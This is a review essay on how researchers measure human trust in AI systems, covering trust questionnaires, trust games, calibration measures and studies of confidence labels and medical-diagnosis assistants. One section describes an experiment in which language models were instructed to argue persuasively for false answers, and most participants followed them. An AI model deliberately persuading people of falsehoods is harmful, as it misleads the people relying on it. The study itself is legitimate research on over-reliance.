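Suppose a new loan officer has barely used the bank's system and gives low ratings to nearly every statement on the questionnaire. An experienced colleague trusts the system on salaried applicants but distrusts it on the self-employed, so she gives fairly high ratings to both the statements expressing trust and those expressing distrust.

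| | New officer | Experienced officer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven trust items | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Average of the five distrust items | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Distrust average after recoding | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Single trust score | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Both officers get the same single score, although the new one has hardly any opinion of the system and the experienced one has two firm opinions.

Jian and colleagues used one score for trust and distrust because the two had a correlation of about −0.95 in their data, where −1 would mean that one always falls in exact step as the other rises. Scharowski and colleagues checked whether this holds for AI by showing 1,485 US residents two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. Each person saw one system work well and the other work badly. The good chatbot answered basic questions correctly, while the bad one made errors such as saying that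 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

The scale easily separated good systems from bad. Average trust was 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one, and average distrust was 2.3 and 4.8. The gaps were similar for the cars.

The researchers then compared two statistical models of the answers, one with a single underlying attitude and one with separate attitudes of trust and distrust. The two-attitude model fitted better, meeting the usual standard on two of the three fit indices, while the single-attitude model met none. On the third index, where values below 0.06 count as good, the two-attitude model scored 0.103 and the single-attitude model 0.157, so even the better model did not fully account for the answers.

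The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70. Even this figure probably exaggerates how opposed they are, because it combines ratings of good and bad systems, and a bad system lowers trust and raises distrust in almost everyone. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

Some of the separation between trust and distrust may come from the wording. The distrust items are all negative statements, and people who misread or skim such statements can produce a second factor that has nothing to do with distrust. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that theory supports the distinction and that negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust than with low trust. But their questionnaire on feelings also splits into positive and negative words, so the same habit of answering could explain that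 pattern.

They advise researchers to report two averages instead of recoding items to produce a single score. This makes sense whether or not the two attitudes are distinct, because a reader can calculate the single score from the two averages but not the averages from the single score.

If trust and distrust can both be high, a trust score alone does not show whether someone is suspicious of the system. Scharowski and colleagues think that high scores on both may be best for users of a general-purpose chatbot, such as someone who lets it write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. But the two averages do not show whether users distrust the system on the right tasks. An officer who trusted the system on self-employed applicants and distrusted it on salaried ones could get the same scores as the experienced officer in the table. A bank would learn more by asking about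 each kind of task separately.

### Three items instead of twelve

Researchers usually give the 12-question scale once, at the end, because answering it after every few decisions would disrupt the work. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) made a version short enough to repeat. They gave the full scale to 540 people who had read a short story about an AI system, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans, then chose three of the items that related most closely to the total score and to people's intention to use the system. The items cover whether the person is confident in the assistant, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it.

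In two further studies, with 362 people, about half the participants rated the phone-plan assistant on all 12 items and the rest on only three. On the short version, the assistant averaged 2.7 after recommending a poor plan and 5.2 after recommending a good one, a wider gap than on the full scale (3.5 and 5.1). Ratings on the short version also fell when the assistant had favoured companies that paid for a high position, although none of the three items mentions integrity.

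The short score also predicted people's stated intention to follow the assistant. Together with personal characteristics and the version of the story, it accounted for 85% and 88% of the variation in that intention. The researchers measured intention with another questionnaire about the same story, using statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Somebody who has just called an assistant reliable will naturally agree with these. McGrath and colleagues note that people do not always act as they intend, and call for tests against real behaviour. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, accepts that both versions predict intention to rely but warns that a trust score does not measure competence.

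The short version also has no distrust items, so the argument about recoding doesn't apply to it. McGrath and colleagues found two factors in the full scale too, but considered its 12 items consistent enough for a single score. A low score on the three items alone could come from the new officer, who has no basis for trust, or from someone who has caught the system making mistakes.

### Staking money on the AI

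The trust game, which economists devised in the 1990s, replaces the rating with a decision about money. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had people play it with a chatbot after a conversation of at least four minutes. Each player received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return:

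Player's final points = 100 − points sent + points returned

A player who sends 40 keeps 60, and the chatbot receives 120. The player ends with 120 if the chatbot returns half and 60 if it returns nothing.

A partner interested only in points would keep everything, so a player who expects that should send nothing. Researchers therefore interpret sending a larger amount as greater trust that the partner will give something back, as *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) explains. An advantage of this measure is that overstating one's trust costs money.

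The amount a player sends in a trust game also depends on how much risk they like to take. *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025) describes the game as modelling trust as the financial risk a player will accept. A cautious person may send little even to a partner they consider trustworthy. Researchers could check this by offering the same people a gamble with similar payoffs and no partner.

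The game also involves a different kind of trust from the loan officer's. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told players that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, so players had to guess whether it would share. The officer needs to know whether the system can predict defaults, and its willingness to share would not show that.

The experiment included 2,400 people in six countries and varied how humanlike the chatbot seemed by changing its name, response speed and the warmth of its replies. People who talked to the most humanlike version sent almost exactly as many points as those who talked to the least humanlike one, and did not report significantly more trust. They did write more messages, so the design affected some of their behaviour.

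Behavioural measures like this are uncommon. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in agents that look almost human, found 46 studies that used only self-reports and seven that also observed decisions or actions. Five of those seven used hypothetical scenarios or static pictures of the agent.

### How closely reported trust and reliance are related

Spillner and colleagues compared the two directly. Their participants imagined working in a university support office and judged whether 15 students were likely to graduate or drop out. An AI offered a prediction for each student and was right about 11 of them. About half the participants used the one-step procedure and the rest the two-step procedure, and about half of each group also saw an explanation. Participants learned whether their decisions were right only at the end. In total, 298 people completed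 the task and a trust questionnaire.

Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and, among people who had given a first answer, the switch rate. At that correlation, someone with above-average trust has roughly a 58% chance of following the AI more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The correlation is low partly because each person in the two-step group initially disagreed with the AI in only about six cases. Their switch rates are therefore imprecise, which weakens the correlation with trust. By a rough calculation, removing that noise would raise the correlation to about 0.35, but trust would still leave most of the differences in reliance unexplained.

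The procedure also affected the two measures differently. Spillner and colleagues tested whether asking people for a first answer would reduce over-reliance, as earlier work had suggested. Instead, people in the two-step group accepted significantly more of the wrong advice. The procedure had no overall effect on reported trust. Trust was higher in the two-step group among people who saw explanations (3.34 against 3.09 on a five-point scale) and about the same among those who did not (3.20 against 3.25). The questionnaire alone would not have revealed the increase in over-reliance. However, that increase was measured on only four wrong recommendations, which were the same for everyone, so it may not hold for other cases.

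People who said they knew the subject well reported more trust in the AI, but they did not follow it more. Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are distinct but related, and that studies should measure both.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of automation and also found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low.

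How well a questionnaire predicts behaviour may depend on the kind of trust it asks about. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city. They then talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts, and decided again. Depending on the chatbot's style, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the chatbot's competence and their emotional trust, which is roughly how comfortable they felt relying on it. Only trust in its competence predicted whether they followed it, and the relationship was weak.

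This result needs some caution. The two kinds of trust correlated at about 0.77, so their effects are hard to separate. People also gave the ratings after deciding, so those who had just sided with the chatbot may have called it competent to justify their choice. The budget question had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether following the chatbot was a mistake. People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI trusted the chatbot's competence less but followed it more, which again suggests that attitude and behaviour can diverge.

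Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found a similar split in interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but went to the AI for help more often. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is. Pal and colleagues also count turning to a source for help as "reliance", but a student who often asks a chatbot and checks its answers does not necessarily follow them.

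### When people trust the AI whose mistakes they miss

Even if ratings predicted reliance perfectly, they might not predict good decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a photographed meal was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI gave a recommendation and, for 65 participants, explained it by showing four similar plates for half the meals and listing the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

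Participants trusted the AI more when it explained its recommendations by listing ingredients than when it showed similar plates (3.68 versus 3.44 out of 5). When the AI's recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredients and 63% with similar plates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations. A designer who chose between them by trust ratings would have picked the one that led to more wrong answers when the AI was wrong.

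The study's results suggest that trust ratings can match how much people rely on advice and still fail to predict how well they perform. This is narrower than the claim the study is often cited for, that trust ratings do not predict what people do. The question had two possible answers, so people who got it wrong after wrong advice had followed that advice. They did so 52% of the time when the explanation used ingredients and 37% when it used similar plates. They followed right advice about equally often with both (81% and 78%). People therefore relied more on the explanation they trusted more, but their performance did not improve because the extra reliance was on wrong advice.

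In another comparison from the same experiment, people who saw either kind of explanation both trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendation (3.56 against 3.17) and made more correct decisions (74% against 68%).

Ratings also changed with the task. In a companion experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answers, which forced them to study its explanations. They trusted the AI more when it explained its answers with similar plates than with ingredients, the reverse of the result among people making their own decisions. A trust rating collected in a demonstration may therefore be a poor predictor of how much people trust the AI when they use it to make decisions.

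### Where ratings do track behaviour

The best-known evidence that trust ratings do predict behaviour comes from operators of automated systems. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust ratings and their use of the automation. Operators worked manually when they distrusted the automation, and they monitored it less when they trusted it more.

These findings and the low correlations may both be right, because the studies seem to address different questions. Muir and Moray connected trust to the properties of the automation. When a machine gets worse, most people will trust it less and use it less, so both measures fall. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, everyone used the same AI on the same 15 cases, so differences in trust came from the people, including how they use a rating scale and how they feel about AI in general. A bank could reasonably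 use questionnaires to learn which of two systems its staff trust more, but it would have much less reason to use them to identify which officers accept bad advice.

The finding about monitoring suggests that trust ratings may be better at predicting whether people check advice than whether they accept it. A distrustful officer might check every recommendation and still accept most of them because they turn out to be right. That officer's agreement rate would look the same as a trusting colleague's, but the bank could see the difference in how often each opened the file.

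### Effort, time pressure and social cost

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists trust as one influence on how much people rely on automation that is always present, alongside accuracy, task difficulty and previous experience.

Checking advice takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence that people prefer less demanding ways of thinking, even in medical diagnosis. An officer who doubts a recommendation may have to read a 40-page file to check it. If the officer doesn't read it, the questionnaire may record a doubt that didn't affect the decision.

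Time pressure makes it harder to check an AI's answers and can leave people with no alternative to using it. The student working at two in the morning might distrust the AI but still rely on it because there is nobody else to ask. Pal and colleagues cite research in which people relied on AI without really trusting it, particularly when they were short of time or the decision was difficult.

In the interviews, students also reported avoiding experts they trusted because they feared looking incompetent, whereas they could question an AI privately. At work, social pressure could also favour following the system's recommendation, because an officer who wrongly overrides it has to explain the decision alone, while one who follows it can cite the software's recommendation.

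Neither Pal and colleagues nor Buçinca and colleagues varied time pressure or social cost experimentally, so this explanation is plausible but largely untested. If officers accept doubtful recommendations because they have four minutes per application, warning them about the system's errors should lower their trust scores without changing many decisions. Giving them ten minutes might change their decisions but not their scores.

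## How to measure whether trust matches reliability

A trust score of 5.2 out of 7 can't be compared directly with a system's accuracy, so nobody can tell whether it is too high. A bank can instead ask its loan officers what percentage of the time they think the system is right, then subtract the system's actual accuracy from their answer.

### One number for the whole system

The simplest measure of trust calibration is

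Trust gap = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

If an officer thinks the system is right 90% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, the gap is +10 points and the officer over-trusts it. An officer who estimates 65% has a gap of −15 points and under-trusts it. Two officers with gaps of +15 and −15 average to zero, so a bank should also report the average size of the gaps, ignoring sign.

Gaps can also cancel out within one person. The system in the earlier example is 80% accurate overall, 90% on salaried applicants and 60% on the self-employed. An officer who expects 80% accuracy on every application has an overall gap of zero, but a gap of −10 points on salaried applicants and +20 points on the self-employed.

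This officer's trust lacks what the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is low if an officer's estimates range only from 75% to 85% while the system's accuracy ranges from 60% to 90%. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. An officer with functional specificity trusts the system on some tasks and not others, and one with temporal specificity trusts it less after an update makes it worse. To measure resolution or specificity, the bank has to ask officers for a separate estimate for each kind of application, and ask again when the system changes.

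### Confidence in each answer

Researchers can also ask people to rate how likely each answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) summarise such ratings with two measures that engineers also use to test models.

The first is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by the confidence people gave them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right:

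Calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Zero is perfect. The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so a high value can mean over-trust, under-trust or a mixture.

The second measure is for discrimination, or telling right answers from wrong ones. Imagine that an officer accepts every recommendation above some level of confidence. A strict cut-off lets through few wrong recommendations but also few right ones, and a lenient cut-off lets through more of both. Plotting the share of right recommendations accepted against the share of wrong ones, for every possible cut-off, gives the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar). The area under the curve, or AUC, is 1 if some cut-off separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 if confidence is no better than a coin toss. It also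 has a simpler meaning:

AUC = the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half

A plain choice to accept or reject gives only one point on the curve, so researchers need graded confidence to calculate the area.

Here are three officers who each judge the same ten recommendations, of which eight are right:

| | Officer C | Officer D | Officer E |
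|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 8 right ones | 80% in each | 100% in four, 60% in four | 60% in each |
| Confidence in the 2 wrong ones | 80% in each | 100% in one, 60% in the other | 30% in each |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 0 | −26 points |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Officer C is right on average but cannot tell which recommendations are bad. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about models. A model that gives 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

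Officer E has the worst calibration but is the most useful of the three. If the bank asked each officer to reread the two recommendations they trusted least, E would find both errors. C and D would each find 0.4 errors on average, the same as if they had picked two recommendations at random. The bank could also correct E's low confidence by showing E the system's record, but that wouldn't help C, who already knows it.

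Both measures need many answers. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, each participant rated 40 answers, which was enough for a rough AUC per person. But each bin held so few of one person's answers that the researchers calculated calibration error only for whole groups. In a pooled figure, one person's over-trust can offset another's under-trust.

### What most studies do instead

Most experiments on trust calibration use a cruder measure. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers that tried to bring people's trust into line with what a system could do. The most common test compared trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one, and researchers described trust as calibrated if people trusted the more reliable system more.

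Wischnewski and colleagues object that this shows only that people rank the two systems correctly. Someone who thinks a system with 60% accuracy is right 85% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy is right 95% of the time, would pass the test while over-trusting the worse system by 25 points. Some studies correlate trust with reliability, which has a similar weakness because a person who always guesses 20 points too high gets a perfect correlation.

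Another 18 papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could hand some images to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out the ideal number to hand over, and counted anything above that as over-trust. But participants may also delegate too much because they want less work.

These are the more careful studies in the field, because the survey included only those that related trust to the system's ability in some way. If an experiment shows only that an explanation raised trust, we cannot tell whether the increase was deserved.

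### What readers can tell from a model's explanation

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, assign probabilities to the words they might produce next. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate how probable a model's chosen answer was compared with the alternatives. Steyvers and colleagues compared this measure of the model's confidence with the confidence of people who saw only the question and the model's written explanation.

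They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. All three are far weaker than current models, so the exact figures may not apply to today's assistants. The method is still a good example of how to measure both people's trust and a model's reliability.

In the first experiment, 122 people rated explanations in the models' usual style. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence and 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' confidence. This means that, given one right and one wrong answer, a model was more confident in the right one about three times in four, and a reader about three times in five. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on multiple-choice questions.

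The size of that overestimate depends partly on how the researchers picked the questions. They chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and as a result the two models that answered multiple-choice questions were right only 50% and 55% of the time. Participants may have looked over-trusting on this set because they expected the accuracy a chatbot has on ordinary questions. The readers' low AUC is harder to explain this way, because AUC doesn't change when all of a person's ratings rise or fall by the same amount.

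A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. When the text began with "I am not sure", readers' confidence fell, as it should. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

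The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but participants' own answers to the questions did not. Most people lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they answered differently from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A loan officer who correctly doubts a recommendation has the same problem unless the file or a colleague can provide the information needed for a better decision.

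Copying the model's confidence exactly would not solve the problem either. Yona and colleagues report that models' confidence usually has an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85 in published tests of factual questions. In their simulation, a model whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71 is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing that to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding 52% of its correct ones.

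### Whether people learn from an assistant's mistakes

Participants in that study had no experience with the model, but somebody who uses an assistant every week might learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with about a thousand people.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. In the first experiment, they got 49% right, about what guessing would give. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an advisor and answered those five again. The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the last experiment) instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

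The advisor established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all, half or none of them. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own first answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table gives the share who switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Right 100% of the time before | Right 50% | Right 0% |
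|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure of first answer | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure, and correct | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant sure, and correct | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant sure, half of them correct | yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people took the model's track record into account, though 61% in the first experiment still followed a model that had just been wrong four times in a row. They had little confidence in their own answers, averaging 21%. From such ratings, the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched to the model's answer by chance.

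Without feedback, the assistant's track record made no difference. Because the first two experiments took place at different times, the third assigned feedback at random. To make persuasion harder, the last conversation in the third experiment was about the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer for the assistant that had always been right, and 21% for the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 48% and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, 42% switched after a discussion, compared with 17% after a single line stating the assistant's answer.

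Jones and colleagues describe the gap between 67% and 21% as calibration, and in one sense it is. But the last piece of advice in that experiment was always false, so everyone who switched made a mistake, and the people who had learned that the assistant was reliable were the easiest to mislead. In the first experiment, too, 96% followed a previously perfect assistant to a false answer. Like Officer C, these participants knew how reliable the assistant was on average but could not tell when it was wrong.

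The design also partly explains the result without feedback. Both assistants agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two. The always-right assistant disagreed when the participant was wrong, and the always-wrong one when the participant was right, but the participant had been confident each time and could not see the difference. Participants could identify the bad assistant only by the quality of its arguments. In a field they know well, people might notice that an assistant keeps contradicting things they are sure of. Such contradictions would have been a poor guide on these questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

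People could partly tell the model's true claims from its false ones. In the early conversations of the third experiment, without feedback, the model won people over 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Yet the people who had resisted its false claims were no more suspicious of it in the last conversation. People who were unsure of their own answer had the most reason to ask for advice, but they were the least able to notice when it was bad. Across all four experiments, true answers won people over more often than false ones by about 17 percentage points among people who had been 90% confident in their own answer, and by about 1 point among people who had been 50% confident.

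Participants' beliefs about the assistant matched its reliability better than their reliance on it did. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed both equally. In the first, they rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still followed it. A study that recorded only reliance might therefore find no calibration, even though participants' stated beliefs showed some. Even with feedback, participants could not tell whether the assistant was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

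In the fourth experiment, some advisors were other participants. Across all conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. A perfect record also increased the model's influence much more than a human advisor's. In the last conversation, the model persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, while human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%.

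Several features of the study weaken the evidence that people trust AI more than humans. Participants were not told whether their advisor was a human or an AI, and those who mistook a human for an AI were about as easy to persuade as those who did not (51% and 47%). The human advisors were also ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and experts might have done much better. Even when defending the right answer, the human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. The model's messages were also about four times as long, and in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, length alone made readers more confident.

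Five short conversations cannot show what happens over months of use, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The models also defended falsehoods by design, which may be more or less convincing than an accidental error. However, the feedback was better than most people get. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

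### Showing the model's confidence

When feedback is slow or missing, a system can at least show a confidence level for each answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how much good confidence labels help and how much bad ones harm. The 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles and could change their answers after seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was right on half the puzzles. Each piece of advice was labeled high, medium or low confidence.

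In eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. In seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by 2 points. People tended to accept wrong advice labelled high confidence and reject right advice labelled low confidence. They rated advice with fitting labels only slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 out of 4), so they barely noticed the difference.

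Fregosi and colleagues call confidence labels "well calibrated" when they match whether each answer is correct, but this is closer to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A calibrated model should be wrong one time in ten when its confidence is 90%, and their design would class each of those errors as miscalibrated. The 18-point difference is therefore between a signal that is always right and one that is always backwards. No real system has a signal that is always right, and a bank would soon withdraw a system whose signal was always backwards. The two kinds of label also came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles may explain part of the difference.

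*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) varied calibration in the usual sense. Participants guessed which city a photograph showed, with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time in every group. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average stated confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
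|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People lost about 40% of the benefit when the AI's confidence was only ten points too low or too high. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem, and stated trust was about the same in all three groups.

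In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised that the AI's stated confidence was wrong, but their decisions were no better overall. It seems to be easier to convince people that a system is flawed than to teach them how large the flaw is. Participants could have corrected the stated confidence by adding or subtracting ten points, but they trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, although the AI was as accurate as before.

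People may also misjudge a probability that is correct. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, describes the weight they give to a stated probability p as

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value earlier research fitted to people in the United States, a stated 90% has the weight of about 79%, and a stated 10% that of about 17%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) asked people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain, and how likely they were to approve a loan given a forecast of repayment. Calibrating the model did not by itself make decisions follow its predictions more closely. Decisions did so once the researchers also exaggerated the probabilities to offset the weighting, showing a true 79% as roughly 90%. People reported the same trust whichever version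 they saw.

The exaggerated figures may lead to more sensible decisions, but an officer who copied the 90% into an applicant's file would be recording a false number. Nizri and colleagues also measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, but following them closely is desirable only to the extent that they are good.

A chatbot's answer can contain several claims, of which only some are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a language model's answer. Four of the answers were right. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

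Participants agreed with the model more often when uncertain words were shaded (73%) than when no uncertainty was shown (67%). The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so shading made people more willing to agree but no more selective. Showing scores for each step did not change how often people agreed, but they checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when no uncertainty was shown, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. None of the displays improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty scores were too optimistic, which would mean that participants replaced some of their own checking with a detailed display of unreliable scores.

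### Checking in real conversations

In all these experiments, participants worked on questions they hadn't chosen. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines how people respond to a chatbot when they ask their own questions. It uses 489,283 exchanges from ShareChat and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. Each exchange consists of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

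A language model sorted these replies into three groups. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and "challenging" meant disputing the answer or proposing another. All other replies counted as "accepting", even if the user just moved on. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. A human reviewer examined a sample of the replies labelled as checking or challenging and found that about nine in ten of the labels were correct. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

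Users often had little to check the answers against. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and 1.3% contained a written web address.

The 28.7% rate of questioning answers can't show whether users' scepticism was well calibrated unless we also know which answers were right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. One group of users might question all 200 wrong answers and 87 right ones, which would show that they are very good at telling wrong answers from right ones. Another group might question answers at random, including about 57 wrong ones and 230 right ones, which would show no ability to tell them apart. Both groups would have questioned 28.7% of the answers.

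Even the 28.7% leaves out a good deal of checking. The logs do not record whether a user opened a link or searched the web, so a user who verified an answer elsewhere and came back satisfied counts as accepting it. A user who left to check and never replied is not in the data. Users also chose to make the ShareChat conversations public, so these conversations may be unusual.

Researchers could fill part of the gap by having experts grade a random sample of the answers and comparing how often users questioned the correct and incorrect ones. This would measure how selective users' visible scrutiny is. Researchers would still have to ask users how reliable they believed the assistant to be.

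## Should trust match reliability or be as high as possible?

A trust gap counts as an error whether a person trusts the system too much or too little. But a bank that has just installed a good system may worry only about too little trust. If its officers keep rejecting sound recommendations, it will want them to trust the system more, and may not mind if some end up trusting it too much.

### The case for raising trust

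People often reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked doctors to diagnose 30 patients from lists of symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI. For each patient, the doctors gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's, chose a final one, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the AI was right and the doctor's first diagnosis was different, doctors with low trust rejected the AI's diagnosis 68% of the time, and those with higher trust still rejected it 40% of the time.

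This waste is greater when the AI is much better than the person. For example, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents results for MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could look things up.

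As a rough estimate, if the AI and the doctors made their mistakes independently, then in 100 such cases both would be right in about 30, only the AI in 53, only the doctor in 6 and neither in 11. A doctor who always accepted the AI's diagnosis would be right in 83 cases. A doctor who rejected it only in the 6 cases where the doctor alone was right would be right in 89. Also rejecting it in about one in nine of the 53 cases where only the AI was right would cancel that gain.

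On this argument, it doesn't matter why people trust the system. Anything that makes them accept more advice will produce more correct decisions, so a confident tone or an attractive screen works as well as evidence.

The Microsoft results only partly support the premise. Difficult cases like these usually go to specialists or teams from several fields, and IT之家 notes that the study included neither. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. The figures also compare doctors alone with the AI alone, so we can't tell from them which diagnoses a doctor using the system would reject.

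The argument could also justify letting the AI decide alone, which its supporters may not want. If always following the AI gives the best results, the person adds nothing to accuracy. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, recommend giving automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. But an organisation that keeps a person in the process to catch mistakes needs that person to doubt the system sometimes.

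### The case for matching trust to reliability

Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation where it fails, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that works. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Encouraging more trust might have helped the mills, but it would have made the crew even less likely to check their position.

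The doctors in the diagnosis experiment made both kinds of error. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Without help, they were right 74% of the time, while the AI was right 71% of the time, so always following it would not have made them more accurate. The researchers did not assign doctors to levels of trust, so other factors, such as self-confidence, may partly explain these differences.

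Srinivasan and Thomason tried to counteract the effects of trust with an assistant that gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20% across experiments with doctors and lay people. However, people had to rate their trust after every case, because the researchers could not estimate it well from behaviour.

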